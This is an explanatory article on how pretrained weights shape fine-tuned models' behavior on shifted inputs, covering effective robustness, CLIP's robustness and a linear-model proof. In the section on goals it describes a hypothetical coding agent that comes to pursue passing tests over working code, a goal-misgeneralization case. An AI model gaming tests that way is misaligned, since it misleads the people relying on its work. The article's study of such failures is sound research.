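# Pretrained weights as the source of fine-tuned models' behavior on unseen inputs

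## What does it mean for behavior to come from the pretrained weights?

A fine-tuned model is a neural network trained in two stages, first on a large, general body of data and then on a smaller dataset chosen for a particular use. Image classifiers and language models are both commonly trained this way. The smaller dataset largely determines what the model does with inputs that resemble it, but has much less influence on its response to other inputs, which are common in use. An obvious candidate for what determines behavior on those inputs is the pretrained weights, meaning the network's weights at the end of the first stage. Researchers have tested this idea extensively on image classifiers. There is less evidence about language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by writing text and operating software. The question is also larger for agents, since it concerns whether their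 goals come mostly from the first stage and only slightly from everything developers do afterwards.

### Two stages of training

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple units. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and a large network has billions of weights. Training starts from some setting of the weights, measures how wrong the outputs are on a batch of examples (the loss), and shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Repeating this step many times is called gradient descent. Nobody programs what the layers should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an image model whose first layers come to detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

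The last layer, or head, computes the answer from a list of numbers that represents the input, called the features. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, write the whole model as f(x) = vᵀg_B(x), where x is the input, B is all the weights below the head, g_B(x) is the list of features those weights produce, and the head v takes a weighted sum of the features.

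Suppose some developers want a classifier that tells cats from dogs, an example adapted from *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024). They take a network that someone has already trained on millions of varied images (pretraining) and train it further on their own labeled photos (fine-tuning), all of which show animals in daylight. They can use gradient descent to update every weight, both B and the head v (full fine-tuning), or they can freeze B and train only the head (linear probing). Even in full fine-tuning, the head usually starts with random weights because the pretrained network had no output for "cat or dog", so only the layers before it start out pretrained.

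Unseen inputs can be in-distribution (ID) or out-of-distribution (OOD). For a model fine-tuned on daytime photos, a new daytime photo of a dog is ID because it comes from the same distribution as the fine-tuning photos, while a photo of the same dog at midnight is OOD. A high score on new daytime photos does not guarantee a high score on night photos.

Language models go through the same two stages with different material. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next piece of text across a very broad range of writing. Post-training is everything after that: imitation of example answers, training on people's preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries things and training strengthens whatever scored well. For these models, an OOD input is a conversation or task unlike those in post-training. Post-training can change a model substantially. According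 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more initial training.

### What the fine-tuning data leave open

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) compares this to having more unknowns than equations. For example, a + b = 10 has infinitely many solutions. Because the procedure checks only performance on the training distribution, it cannot favor the models that also behave well on other data.

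A toy version of the cat-and-dog classifier with two features shows how this happens. The feature x₁ is +1 for a dog-shaped animal and −1 for a cat-shaped one. The feature x₂ measures the grain that cameras produce in the dark, and is 0 in every daytime photo and 1 at night. The output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the targets are +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and a positive output means "dog". On the daytime photos, w₁ = 1 gives a perfect fit whatever the value of w₂, because x₂ is always 0. Each gradient descent update to w₂ is proportional to x₂, so fine-tuning on these photos leaves w₂ at its pretrained value.

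If w₂ begins at 0 in one run, a dog at night scores 1 + 0 = 1, which is correct. If w₂ begins at −3 in another run, the same dog scores 1 − 3 = −2, and the model calls it a cat, as it will every dog at night. The two models behave identically on daytime images. A network pretrained on images from all hours could have learned that grain is unrelated to species, which would put w₂ near 0. A network that starts from random weights might have w₂ = −3 by accident.

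Both runs minimized the same loss on the same photos. Kumar and colleagues point out that fine-tuning and training from scratch optimize the same training loss and differ only in their initialization. (In practice developers often change the length of training and the size of the steps too, but they don't have to.) Explaining why a pretrained model does better at night therefore requires looking at which minimum gradient descent reaches from a given start, since the loss and the set of weights that minimize it are the same for both runs.

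Unlike in the toy example, full fine-tuning of a real network also changes the features. The same weights process daytime and nighttime photos, so training only on daytime photos can change how the network processes nighttime ones. The pretrained weights can therefore lose some of their influence even over inputs that were not in the fine-tuning set.

The fine-tuning data don't determine OOD behavior, but it doesn't follow that pretraining does, because other factors could also affect it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes the same situation, in which two settings of the weights both do well on the training data but differ on the test data. It attributes the choice between them to the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings toward some solutions over others) and to random effects. Such random effects include the random values in a new head and the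 order in which the photos arrive.

Sometimes the fine-tuning data determine which features a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they thought were cancerous. A model that uses the ink fits such data better than one that ignores it, so training will tend to favor the ink from almost any starting weights, and two identically trained models should share the defect. When the fine-tuning data favor the wrong answer, a better pretrained model would not obviously fix the problem.

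### The swap test

Every weight in a fully fine-tuned model is the sum of its pretrained value and the change from fine-tuning. In that sense, all of the model's behavior comes from both, and asking what share of a mistake belongs to each is a bit like asking how much of a rectangle's area is due to its width. We can instead ask what would happen if one of the two were different, which does have an answer.

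To compare how much the pretrained model and the fine-tuning data contribute to a fine-tuned model's out-of-distribution behavior, we can swap each while holding the other fixed. Whichever swap changes the behavior more is, in the sense that matters here, the larger source of it. For example, fine-tuning two pretrained models, A and B, on each of two sets of daytime photos gives four fine-tuned models. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the two built on A classify 85% and 83% of night photos correctly, and the two built on B classify 64% and 66%. Changing the pretrained model moves accuracy by 17 to 21 points and changing the photos moves it by 2, so it would be fair to call pretraining the main source of accuracy at night. With other scores, changing the photos could have the larger effect, or A could do better with one set of photos and B with the other, in which case neither source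 explains the result on its own.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) describe this two-by-two design for language models, including the mixed outcome, and call it cross-tuning. They also run each of the four combinations several times with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random head and the order of the data), a control that the invented figures lack. These runs are needed because a gap between combinations means little if reruns of a single combination differ by as much.

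If model A is also the better classifier by day, its lead at night may only reflect that. Research on image models therefore often uses effective robustness, the OOD accuracy left over after subtracting what ID accuracy would predict. Pretrained models can also differ in architecture, size, data and training time, so swapping one for another does not identify which of these caused the difference in behavior. A cleaner experiment would be to pretrain one architecture many times, changing only one thing. Itzhak and colleagues judge that too costly for models of the size they study, but Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, do it with small models by changing only the pretraining seed.

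The result also depends on how different the swapped items are. Using two nearly identical pretrained models and two sharply opposed datasets will make the data look decisive, and the opposite choice will make pretraining look decisive. No single measure of how much pretraining matters therefore holds for every pair. Behavior that comes from pretraining can also still change. In the toy classifier, the value of w₂ came entirely from the starting point, but a handful of labeled night photos would have changed it.

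### Features, dispositions and goals

"The model got it from pretraining" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is that fine-tuned models inherit features and abilities. The cat-and-dog classifier can pick out an ear in poor light because pretraining had already produced features that respond to such ears. A language model post-trained into an assistant can still translate Portuguese, even if the post-training data contained none.

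A stronger claim is that fine-tuned models inherit dispositions, meaning how they tend to act when they could act in several ways. In *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) informally define capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. One propensity they list is the habit of answering as an expert without the necessary information. A model with that habit may be able to recognize that a passage does not contain the answer, and still give one. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats such failures as a separate category because more ability would not fix them.

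The strongest claim is that fine-tuned models inherit goals. A goal here is an outcome that a system steers toward across varied situations, including ones unlike its training. The cat-and-dog classifier has no goals in any useful sense because it only outputs a label, but an agent that writes software might have them. Suppose that post-training rewards the agent whenever its program passes a set of tests. Throughout training, the goals "make the tests pass" and "make the program work" lead to the same actions. When the agent is given a job with faulty tests, the two goals lead to different actions, much as the two values of w₂ gave different results at night. If the agent stays skilled in the new setting but pursues the wrong one of the two goals, this is goal misgeneralization, the subject of both *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) and the paper by Shah and colleagues.

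This definition depends only on behavior. Shah and colleagues similarly count behavior as consistent with a goal if it can be viewed as performing that task well, whether or not the model represents the goal internally or desires anything. Their test applies to one setting at a time, and several goals may fit the same behavior in a single setting, so the definition here requires the steering to persist across many. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, use a stricter definition that requires a system to select its actions by predicting whether they lead to outcomes it favors. It is unsettled whether language models do this. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, argue that behavior alone cannot show how an agent represents its objectives. A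 behavioral definition can be used without settling that dispute, but it sometimes counts a bundle of habits as a goal.

A model's diligence, or how hard it works at a task a user has set, is a disposition. It is also separate from the model's goals, which concern the outcome it steers toward when the user's instructions don't cover the situation. Diligence is close to what *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines as goal-directedness, the propensity to use one's resources and capabilities toward a given goal.

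Evidence that a model inherited features from pretraining is not evidence that it inherited a disposition, and evidence of an inherited disposition is not evidence of an inherited goal. The features that let a model recognize an insult are equally useful to a polite model and a rude one. A model that hedges every sentence has a disposition, but it may not be hedging to bring about any particular outcome. Inference in the other direction is safer, because a model that had inherited a goal would need inherited ways of acting on it. Some writers expect all three to be inherited together as a persona, a character with its own traits and aims that the model learned to simulate from text. That hypothesis needs its own evidence, which a swap test on night photos cannot provide, however clear the result. The relevant test would give two different pretrained models the same post-training, put both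 in situations unlike that post-training, and check whether they steer toward different outcomes while remaining equally able to reach either.

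## Do pretrained models hold up better on shifted data than their ordinary accuracy predicts?

Most of the evidence on what fine-tuned models inherit from pretraining comes from measuring their accuracy on shifted photographs. Pretrained models are usually more accurate on these than models trained from scratch, but they are usually more accurate on ordinary test photographs too. Effective robustness accounts for this by measuring how far a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what its ordinary accuracy predicts. By this measure, pretrained models have a clear advantage before fine-tuning and partway through it, but on some test sets they have none by the end. The founding results, from 2020 to 2024, concern image classifiers, and the main dispute about them is which test set should be used to measure ordinary accuracy.

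### A straight line through hundreds of models

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. The models sort photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million training images. One of the shifted test sets, ImageNetV2, contains new photographs gathered by following the original procedure as closely as possible. All 78 standard models (those trained on ImageNet without special measures for robustness) did worse on the new photographs, but plotting each model's accuracy on ImageNetV2 against its accuracy on the original test set gave an almost perfect straight line. The fit was nearly as close for ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds.

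In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found similar lines for satellite images, wildlife cameras and several variants of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes. On CIFAR-10.2, a replication of CIFAR-10, the line accounted for 99.7% of the variation among 1,060 models, which included old methods such as nearest neighbors as well as neural networks. Training for longer, or on anything from 1% to 80% of the images, moved a model along the line but not off it. Other researchers have found the same pattern in models that answer questions about a text.

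Some shifts break the usual linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy. In Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides, the shifted images come from a hospital that is absent from the training data. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that models with higher ID accuracy do worse OOD. Where there is no linear trend, ID accuracy predicts little, and it makes no sense to ask whether a pretrained model beats the prediction.

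### Measuring the height above the line

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc_out(f) − β(acc_in(f)),

where acc_in and acc_out are its ID and OOD accuracies, and β(a) is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ID accuracy a. A model on the line has ρ = 0. The line is straightest after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, logit(a) = ln(a/(1 − a)), so β takes the form

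β(a) = logit⁻¹(A · logit(a) + B).

*The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) gives the fitted values A = 0.9225 and B = −0.4896 for ImageNet and ImageNetV2.

Suppose a model scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2. The logit of 0.75 is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. Multiplying by A and adding B gives 0.524, and the inverse logit of 0.524 is 0.628, so the line predicts 62.8%. The model's effective robustness is 69 − 62.8 = 6.2 percentage points. If further training raises its scores to 85% on ImageNet and 75.2% on ImageNetV2, it gets more of the shifted photographs right than before, but its effective robustness falls to zero, because the line predicts 75.2% for a model that scores 85% on ImageNet.

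A model's effective robustness can also rise when its accuracy falls. Suppose a model on the line has 75% ordinary accuracy and 62.8% OOD accuracy. If it answers half of the questions by guessing among the 1,000 classes, those accuracies fall to about 37.6% and 31.5%. The line predicts only 27.7% OOD accuracy for a model with 37.6% ordinary accuracy, so guessing has raised the model's effective robustness by almost 4 points. For this reason, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, which is the change in OOD accuracy that an intervention causes.

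On most of the natural shifts, almost none of the tested techniques raised models' accuracy above the line predicted from their ordinary accuracy. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, but the gains were uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the line and one trained on a billion Instagram images was 1.5 points above it, but one trained on JFT, Google's internal collection of 300 million images, was 0.23 points below. The gains were far larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects, where extra data put models up to 29.1 points above the line. However, a model trained on deliberately perturbed images, without extra data, reached 22.7 points on the same set. High effective robustness therefore doesn't prove that a model benefited from pretraining.

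### What could lift a model off the line

Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model that produces the line and suggests when pretraining should break it. There are two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each input is a list of d numbers scattered around the point yμ with spread σ, and a linear classifier with weights θ outputs the sign of θ·x. Its accuracy is Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The shift moves the center of each class to y(αμ + cΔ) and changes the spread to γσ. Here Δ is a random direction of length 1, and α, c and γ are fixed numbers. Substituting these into the accuracy formula gives

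Φ⁻¹(acc_out) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc_in) + (c/γσ) · cos(θ, Δ).

The first term on the right is a straight line with slope α/γ, the same for every classifier. (Φ⁻¹ stretches the accuracy scale much as the logit does.) The second term depends on the angle between the classifier's weights and the direction of the shift. If the training data contained no information about Δ, the weights point in an unrelated direction, and two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle is then close to zero, typically around 1/√d, and every model falls on the line regardless of how it was trained.

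Pretraining data can contain information about Δ; for example, photographs taken at all hours include information about night. A pretrained network's weights can therefore point partly along Δ, which makes the cosine positive and puts the model above the line. On this account, pretraining helps with a given shift only if the pretraining data contain information about that shift.

The experiments with real images fit this loosely. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet for several tasks. In every task, these networks scored higher on both familiar and shifted images than networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10.2 and the satellite images, they were further along the same line as the other networks. On the wildlife photographs, where the shifted images come from cameras at new locations, they followed a different line. Miller and colleagues conjecture that training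 on ImageNet's varied images makes a network better at handling changes of viewpoint. That would help with a new camera trap but not with satellite images, which are all taken from directly above. They did not test the conjecture, and the wildlife results also changed with weight decay, a fine-tuning setting that keeps the weights small.

### The advantage fades during fine-tuning

Those tests covered only finished models. Andreassen and colleagues measured effective robustness after every epoch (one pass through the fine-tuning data). They fine-tuned six networks pretrained on ImageNet, from the early AlexNet to a wide modern ResNet, on CIFAR-10. They also fine-tuned larger networks from the Big Transfer (BiT) family on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The BiT networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, the fuller ImageNet-21k (about 21,000 classes), or JFT. The shifted test sets were CIFAR-10.1 (another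 replication of CIFAR-10), ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-R.

The pretrained networks rose above the line as fine-tuning began, peaked partway through, and then fell back toward it. A half-trained model's low accuracy can produce effective robustness by itself, as the guessing example shows. But networks that started from random weights passed through the same low accuracies and had no significant effective robustness at any point, which suggests that low accuracy alone doesn't explain the pretrained networks' rise.

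On CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the advantage had disappeared by the end of fine-tuning. One large BiT network, pretrained on JFT and fine-tuned on ImageNet, ended on the line for ImageNetV2 but above it for ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. Andreassen and colleagues say they do not know why these test sets differ. ImageNetV2 contains the same kinds of photograph as ImageNet, whereas ImageNet-R includes kinds of image that are rare in ImageNet (roughly the difference between an in-support and an out-of-support shift). More of the pretraining may therefore survive on inputs that the fine-tuning data cover poorly, although a handful of test sets is not enough to establish that.

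The height of the peak depended on both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data. Among BiT networks pretrained on random fractions of JFT, the peak grew with the amount of data and leveled off at around 32 million images, possibly because every network had the same number of training steps. Larger and more varied pretraining datasets mostly gave higher peaks, though for the smallest BiT network the smallest dataset gave the highest. Training on ordinary ImageNet between ImageNet-21k and CIFAR-10 lowered the peak by about a point. Fine-tuning on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave a higher peak but a lower final accuracy than fine-tuning on 5,000 easy or random ones.

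Andreassen and colleagues tried several ways to keep the advantage, and none worked. One was to mix ImageNet images back in while fine-tuning a network on CIFAR-10. The network's ImageNet accuracy fell from 69% to 39% without the mixing, but only to 63% with it. Its effective robustness still faded, so keeping most of its ImageNet accuracy was evidently not enough to prevent the loss.

In the pretrained BiT runs, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the head, so the features were unchanged when the advantage on ImageNetV2 reached zero. The advantage therefore cannot have disappeared because fine-tuning erased what pretraining supplied; the change was in how the head used the features. The six smaller networks also gained and lost about the same amount whether fine-tuning updated every weight or only the head. Miller and colleagues describe a common explanation, that training pulls a model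 toward patterns that predict better on the training distribution than elsewhere. The head could come to rely on such patterns while the features stay fixed.

Pretraining can contribute to OOD accuracy even when a model's effective robustness is zero, because effective robustness subtracts this contribution by design. Replacing pretrained weights with random ones lowered OOD accuracy in all the comparisons by Miller and colleagues. By the standard of the swap test, pretraining is therefore a source of that accuracy even for a model exactly on the line.

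The vanishing does count against the more specific picture in the toy classifier, where a bad starting value of w₂ leaves daytime accuracy unchanged but halves accuracy at night. That would appear as a large gap in effective robustness, and fine-tuned networks show no such gap on ImageNetV2. The gap may still exist for stronger shifts, but starting from pretrained weights is not in itself a reason to expect it.

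### CLIP and the source of its robustness

The largest gains came from CLIP, used without fine-tuning. OpenAI trained it on 400 million images and captions from the web to represent each image and its caption by similar lists of numbers. To classify a photograph, a user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP picks the one whose numbers are closest to the photograph's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labeled examples of the task. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, report that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points of accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the CLIP models lose about 6.

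Fang and colleagues tried to find which of the many differences between CLIP and an ordinary classifier explains CLIP's robustness. To test the role of language, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs. They trained one set of models on the images with this text, as CLIP was trained, and another on the same images with ordinary class labels. On most of the shifts, the two sets fell on roughly the same line relating ordinary accuracy to shifted accuracy, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's CLIP.

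They also removed language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training does produce robust models. They first trained a network on the images alone, teaching it to recognize two altered copies of one picture as the same. They then fine-tuned it as a classifier, using labels found by searching the captions for class names, which covered only 11% of the images. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% across the shifted sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP trained on the full captions. The two models had similar effective robustness.

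Other candidate explanations for CLIP's robustness did no better than language. Models trained on ImageNet images with a contrastive loss like CLIP's, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes others apart, had little or no effective robustness. Rewording the captions raised effective robustness only as much as mixing in random guesses would. Fang and colleagues conclude that the distribution of training images accounts for nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Andreassen and colleagues found some independent support for this in a BiT network pretrained on JFT, which has no captions. They matched its JFT classes to ImageNet classes by hand and tested it without fine-tuning. Its ImageNet accuracy was about 5 points below CLIP's, but its effective robustness was the same.

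The evidence against dataset size as a cause is weaker. Fang and colleagues rely on earlier findings that training on a random part of ImageNet leaves effective robustness unchanged. In those experiments, the training data and the ID test set came from the same distribution. Andreassen and colleagues varied the amount of data from JFT, a different distribution, and found that peak effective robustness grew with dataset size. The two findings are compatible if more data help only when they add something the ID data lack.

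The YFCC classifier also shows that fine-tuning does not always remove effective robustness. It kept this advantage after fine-tuning on YFCC images, whereas the models that lost their advantage on ImageNetV2 were fine-tuned on ImageNet, the dataset used to place them along the line. The advantage may therefore depend less on pretraining than on the choice of ImageNet as the reference dataset.

### Which test set counts as in-distribution?

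Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) make that objection in detail in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. ImageNet accuracy is in-distribution (ID) accuracy for a model trained on ImageNet, but the ImageNet test photographs are somewhat unfamiliar to a model trained on YFCC. The YFCC model's ImageNet accuracy therefore understates its competence, so the line predicts too low an accuracy on shifted data and the model appears robust.

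Researchers trained some models on ImageNet and others on YFCC, then tested them all on ImageNetV2. When they plotted ImageNetV2 accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the YFCC models lay above the ImageNet models over most of the range. When they plotted it against accuracy on a second in-distribution test set, built from YFCC images, the ImageNet models were mostly higher. The two plots support opposite conclusions about which group is more robust, even though the models and their ImageNetV2 scores are the same in both.

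Their remedy is to predict OOD accuracy from both ID accuracies at once. If a₁ and a₂ are a model's accuracies on the two ID test sets, the prediction becomes

β(a₁, a₂) = logit⁻¹(w₁ · logit(a₁) + w₂ · logit(a₂) + b),

which is a plane instead of a line. Shi and colleagues fit it to models trained on either dataset and on mixtures of the two. Most of the apparent gains then shrink to almost nothing.

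| Models | Shifted test sets | Effective robustness, one ID test set (points) | Effective robustness, two ID test sets (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ImageNet, compared with CIFAR-10 models | CIFAR-10.2 | 3.91 | 0.56 |
| Trained on YFCC, compared with ImageNet models | Average of four ImageNet variants | 2.59 | 0.77 |
| Trained on LAION (captioned web images), compared with ImageNet models | Average of four ImageNet variants | 5.96 | 0.00 |
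| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, not used in the fit | Average of four ImageNet variants | 22.59 | 1.30 |

The improvement is too large to dismiss as the inevitable result of adding a second predictor, which can never worsen a fit on the data used for fitting. For the comparison with LAION on ImageNet-R, the share of variation that the prediction explains rose from 22% to 98%. The last row of the table is also a fair test, because those models were not used in the fit.

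Some gains remain, with the downloaded LAION models 7.5 points above the plane on ImageNet-R. Shi and colleagues also fine-tuned LAION models on ImageNet and blended them with their pretrained weights, and these blended models stay 4.7 points above the plane on average. Shi and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about them because a blend's training distribution is unclear. The method also needs a test set that matches each model's training data, so it does not directly apply to models with private training data, such as OpenAI's original CLIP.

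This objection undermines the idea that models like CLIP learn in an inherently more robust way, since an ImageNet model with the same two ID accuracies would do about as well on most of the shifted sets. But accuracy on the second test set measures how well a model has learned the broader data, which is part of what it gains from pretraining. If OOD accuracy depends on competence with the pretraining distribution as well as the fine-tuning one, then what a model learned in pretraining still affects its behavior on shifted inputs, and the two ID accuracies make that effect easier to predict.

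### Had CLIP already seen the test?

Accuracy on shifted data can also be misleading. Sketches are unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, which consists mostly of photographs, but the web is full of them, so a model trained on web images may never have faced a real shift. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked at ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white sketches. They found that 3.1% of its images had near-duplicates in the LAION training data, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set. Similarity to the training data also helped CLIP, which classified 35% of the sketches correctly when LAION contained nothing much like them and up to 69% when it contained duplicates.

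They tested how much of CLIP's success this explains by removing every LAION image that was closer to a test sketch than any ImageNet image was, about 8.3 million out of 200 million, and retraining CLIP from scratch. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A standard ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy would score roughly 14%, so close matches to the test images account for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

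However, the removal took out only sketches of dogs that resembled the test sketches of dogs. It left in sketches of other animals and objects, from which CLIP could still learn what sketches look like in general. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) separates LAION more broadly, into natural images (57 million) and renditions such as drawings (16 million). CLIP trained only on the natural images does significantly worse on renditions. The paper attributes CLIP's original success on renditions to "domain contamination", meaning that its training data already included images in the style of the test.

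The two experiments suggest that CLIP can combine a familiar style with a familiar object even if that pairing was rare in its pretraining data, but that it performs much worse on styles absent from that data. This agrees with the mathematical model, in which pretraining helps only through the information its data provide about the shift. It also means that "out-of-distribution" has to be defined relative to a particular dataset. A sketch can be far outside the fine-tuning distribution but well within the pretraining distribution, and CLIP's results on sketches are mostly evidence about such inputs.

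### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

Two models at the same point on the plot can still get different images right. Andreassen and colleagues measured this with the dominance probability, the share of images that the less accurate of two models gets right and the more accurate one gets wrong. It is low for pairs of ordinary ImageNet models, which tend to get the same images wrong. It is noticeably higher for zero-shot CLIP and for a BiT network stopped at its peak of effective robustness. About 4.8% of the ImageNet test images are misclassified by every ordinary model in the comparison, and the BiT network got 10% of those right. These 237 images were spread over 198 classes, and Andreassen and colleagues could see no pattern in them.

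By the end of fine-tuning, the BiT network's mistakes had also become like those of ordinary models. CLIP, however, kept some of its unusual pattern of errors. After Andreassen and colleagues trained a new head for it on ImageNet, its effective robustness was close to zero, but its dominance probability was still higher than that of the ordinary models. Comparing accuracies alone would not have revealed this.

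The toy classifier is an extreme case. The model with w₂ = −3 calls every animal at night a cat, and one with w₂ = +3 would call every one a dog. If the night photographs contain equal numbers of cats and dogs, both models score 100% by day and 50% at night, so their effective robustness is identical even though they disagree about every night photograph. A swap test that recorded only accuracy would show no effect from the starting weights, although they determined every answer on the night photographs.

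## On which unseen inputs does the pretrained starting point decide the outcome?

Models fine-tuned from pretrained weights often do better on sketches and other renditions than their standard test accuracy predicts, but hardly ever do so on ImageNetV2. Cohen-Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the contents of the fine-tuning data. On their account, the starting weights determine how a model treats inputs that differ from the fine-tuning examples in ways those examples never differ from one another. Where the fine-tuning data do cover an input, they determine the model's behavior instead, even if the pattern it learns from them is wrong. The paper proves this for a linear classifier, and experiments on image networks mostly agree. Extending the proof to language models requires an approximation that holds for some fine-tuning runs and fails for others.

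### The part of the weights that training never moves

The proof concerns logistic regression. An input x is a list of d numbers, its label y is +1 or −1, and a model with weights w gives the label +1 the probability 1/(1 + e^(−w·x)). Fine-tuning minimizes the sum of log(1 + e^(−y w·x)) over the training examples. Cohen-Wang and colleagues assume that all the training inputs lie in a subspace W smaller than the full d-dimensional space, so some directions are orthogonal to every training input. They also assume that the loss has a minimum, which rules out data that a linear classifier can label perfectly, because the loss would then keep falling as the weights grew.

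Under these assumptions, gradient descent from initial weights w_init, with a suitable step size, converges to

ŵ = w* + proj_W⊥(w_init).

The first term, w*, lies in W and depends only on the data. The second term is the part of the initial weights at right angles to W.

The gradient never touches the second term because it is a sum of multiples of the training inputs:

∇L(w) = −Σ y x / (1 + e^(y w·x)).

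Every training input x lies in W, so every step does too, and the part of the weights at right angles to W keeps its starting value. That part has no effect on the loss, because its product with each training input is zero. Within W the loss is bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, so every run ends at the same w*.

Suppose that every training input is (1, 0) and that three in four have a positive label. The loss is lowest when the predicted probability of a positive label matches this frequency, which requires 1/(1 + e^(−w₁)) = 3/4, or w₁ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. As in the toy cat-and-dog classifier, w₂ keeps its initial value. If one model starts with w₂ = +2 and another with w₂ = −2, both assign (1, 0) a probability of 0.75 after training. For (0, 1), the first assigns 0.88 and the second 0.12, and training on more data of the same kind would not reduce this difference.

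An input can also fall partly inside W. For (1, 1), the two outputs are 1.10 + 2 = 3.10 and 1.10 − 2 = −0.90, or probabilities of 0.96 and 0.29. The data contribute the same 1.10 to both, so the starting point decides whether each probability is above or below one half. The starting point does not decide the outcome for an unseen input that lies entirely in W. For example, (5, 0) never occurs in training, but both models give it a probability above 0.99.

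The result is exact only for plain gradient descent that runs to convergence. If training stops early, w₁ still depends on where it started. Weight decay pulls w₂ toward zero even though the data contain no information about it. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately, which can push the weights out of W. For example, if every training input were (2, 1), equalizing the two coordinates would turn a step along (2, 1) into one along (1, 1).

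### New kinds of input and new proportions of old kinds

Real data such as photographs has no clearly defined subspace, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a looser distinction for it. A shift is in-support if every input from the shifted distribution could reasonably have come from the fine-tuning distribution, and out-of-support if some inputs could not have. For example, night photographs are an out-of-support shift for a classifier fine-tuned only on daytime ones.

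In their example of an in-support shift, 90% of the cats in the fine-tuning photographs are indoors and 90% of the dogs are outdoors, but these proportions are reversed when the model is used. The model has seen both animals in both settings, so no photograph is of a new kind. It can still fail if it learned to rely on the setting.

A second logistic model, with invented numbers, shows why a good starting point does not prevent this. Let x₁ be the animal's apparent shape, which indicates the right species 80% of the time, and x₂ the setting, which does so 90% of the time. Both are +1 when they point to a dog and −1 when they point to a cat. If the two clues err independently and the species are equally common, the loss is lowest at w₁ = ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 and w₂ = ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20. These inputs span the plane, so no direction is at right angles to all of them, and the final weights do not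 depend on the initial ones. Even a pretrained model that starts with w₂ = 0, and so ignores the setting, ends with w₂ ≈ 2.20. Since 2.20 is larger than 1.39, the trained model always follows the setting. It is right 90% of the time on the original distribution and 10% of the time after the reversal.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose, as a rule of thumb, that pretraining can help a model extrapolate but does not correct a bias in the fine-tuning data.

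### Testing the rule on images

One study compared 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet with 55 models pretrained on other data and then fine-tuned on ImageNet. It measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's accuracy on a shifted test set exceeds the accuracy predicted from its ImageNet score, based on the trend among models trained from scratch. On ImageNetV2, the highest effective robustness of any pretrained model was 1.80 points. The largest of these models had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion image-text pairs, so scale alone evidently doesn't overcome the added difficulty of ImageNetV2. On ImageNet-Sketch, some of the same models scored far above the predicted accuracy.

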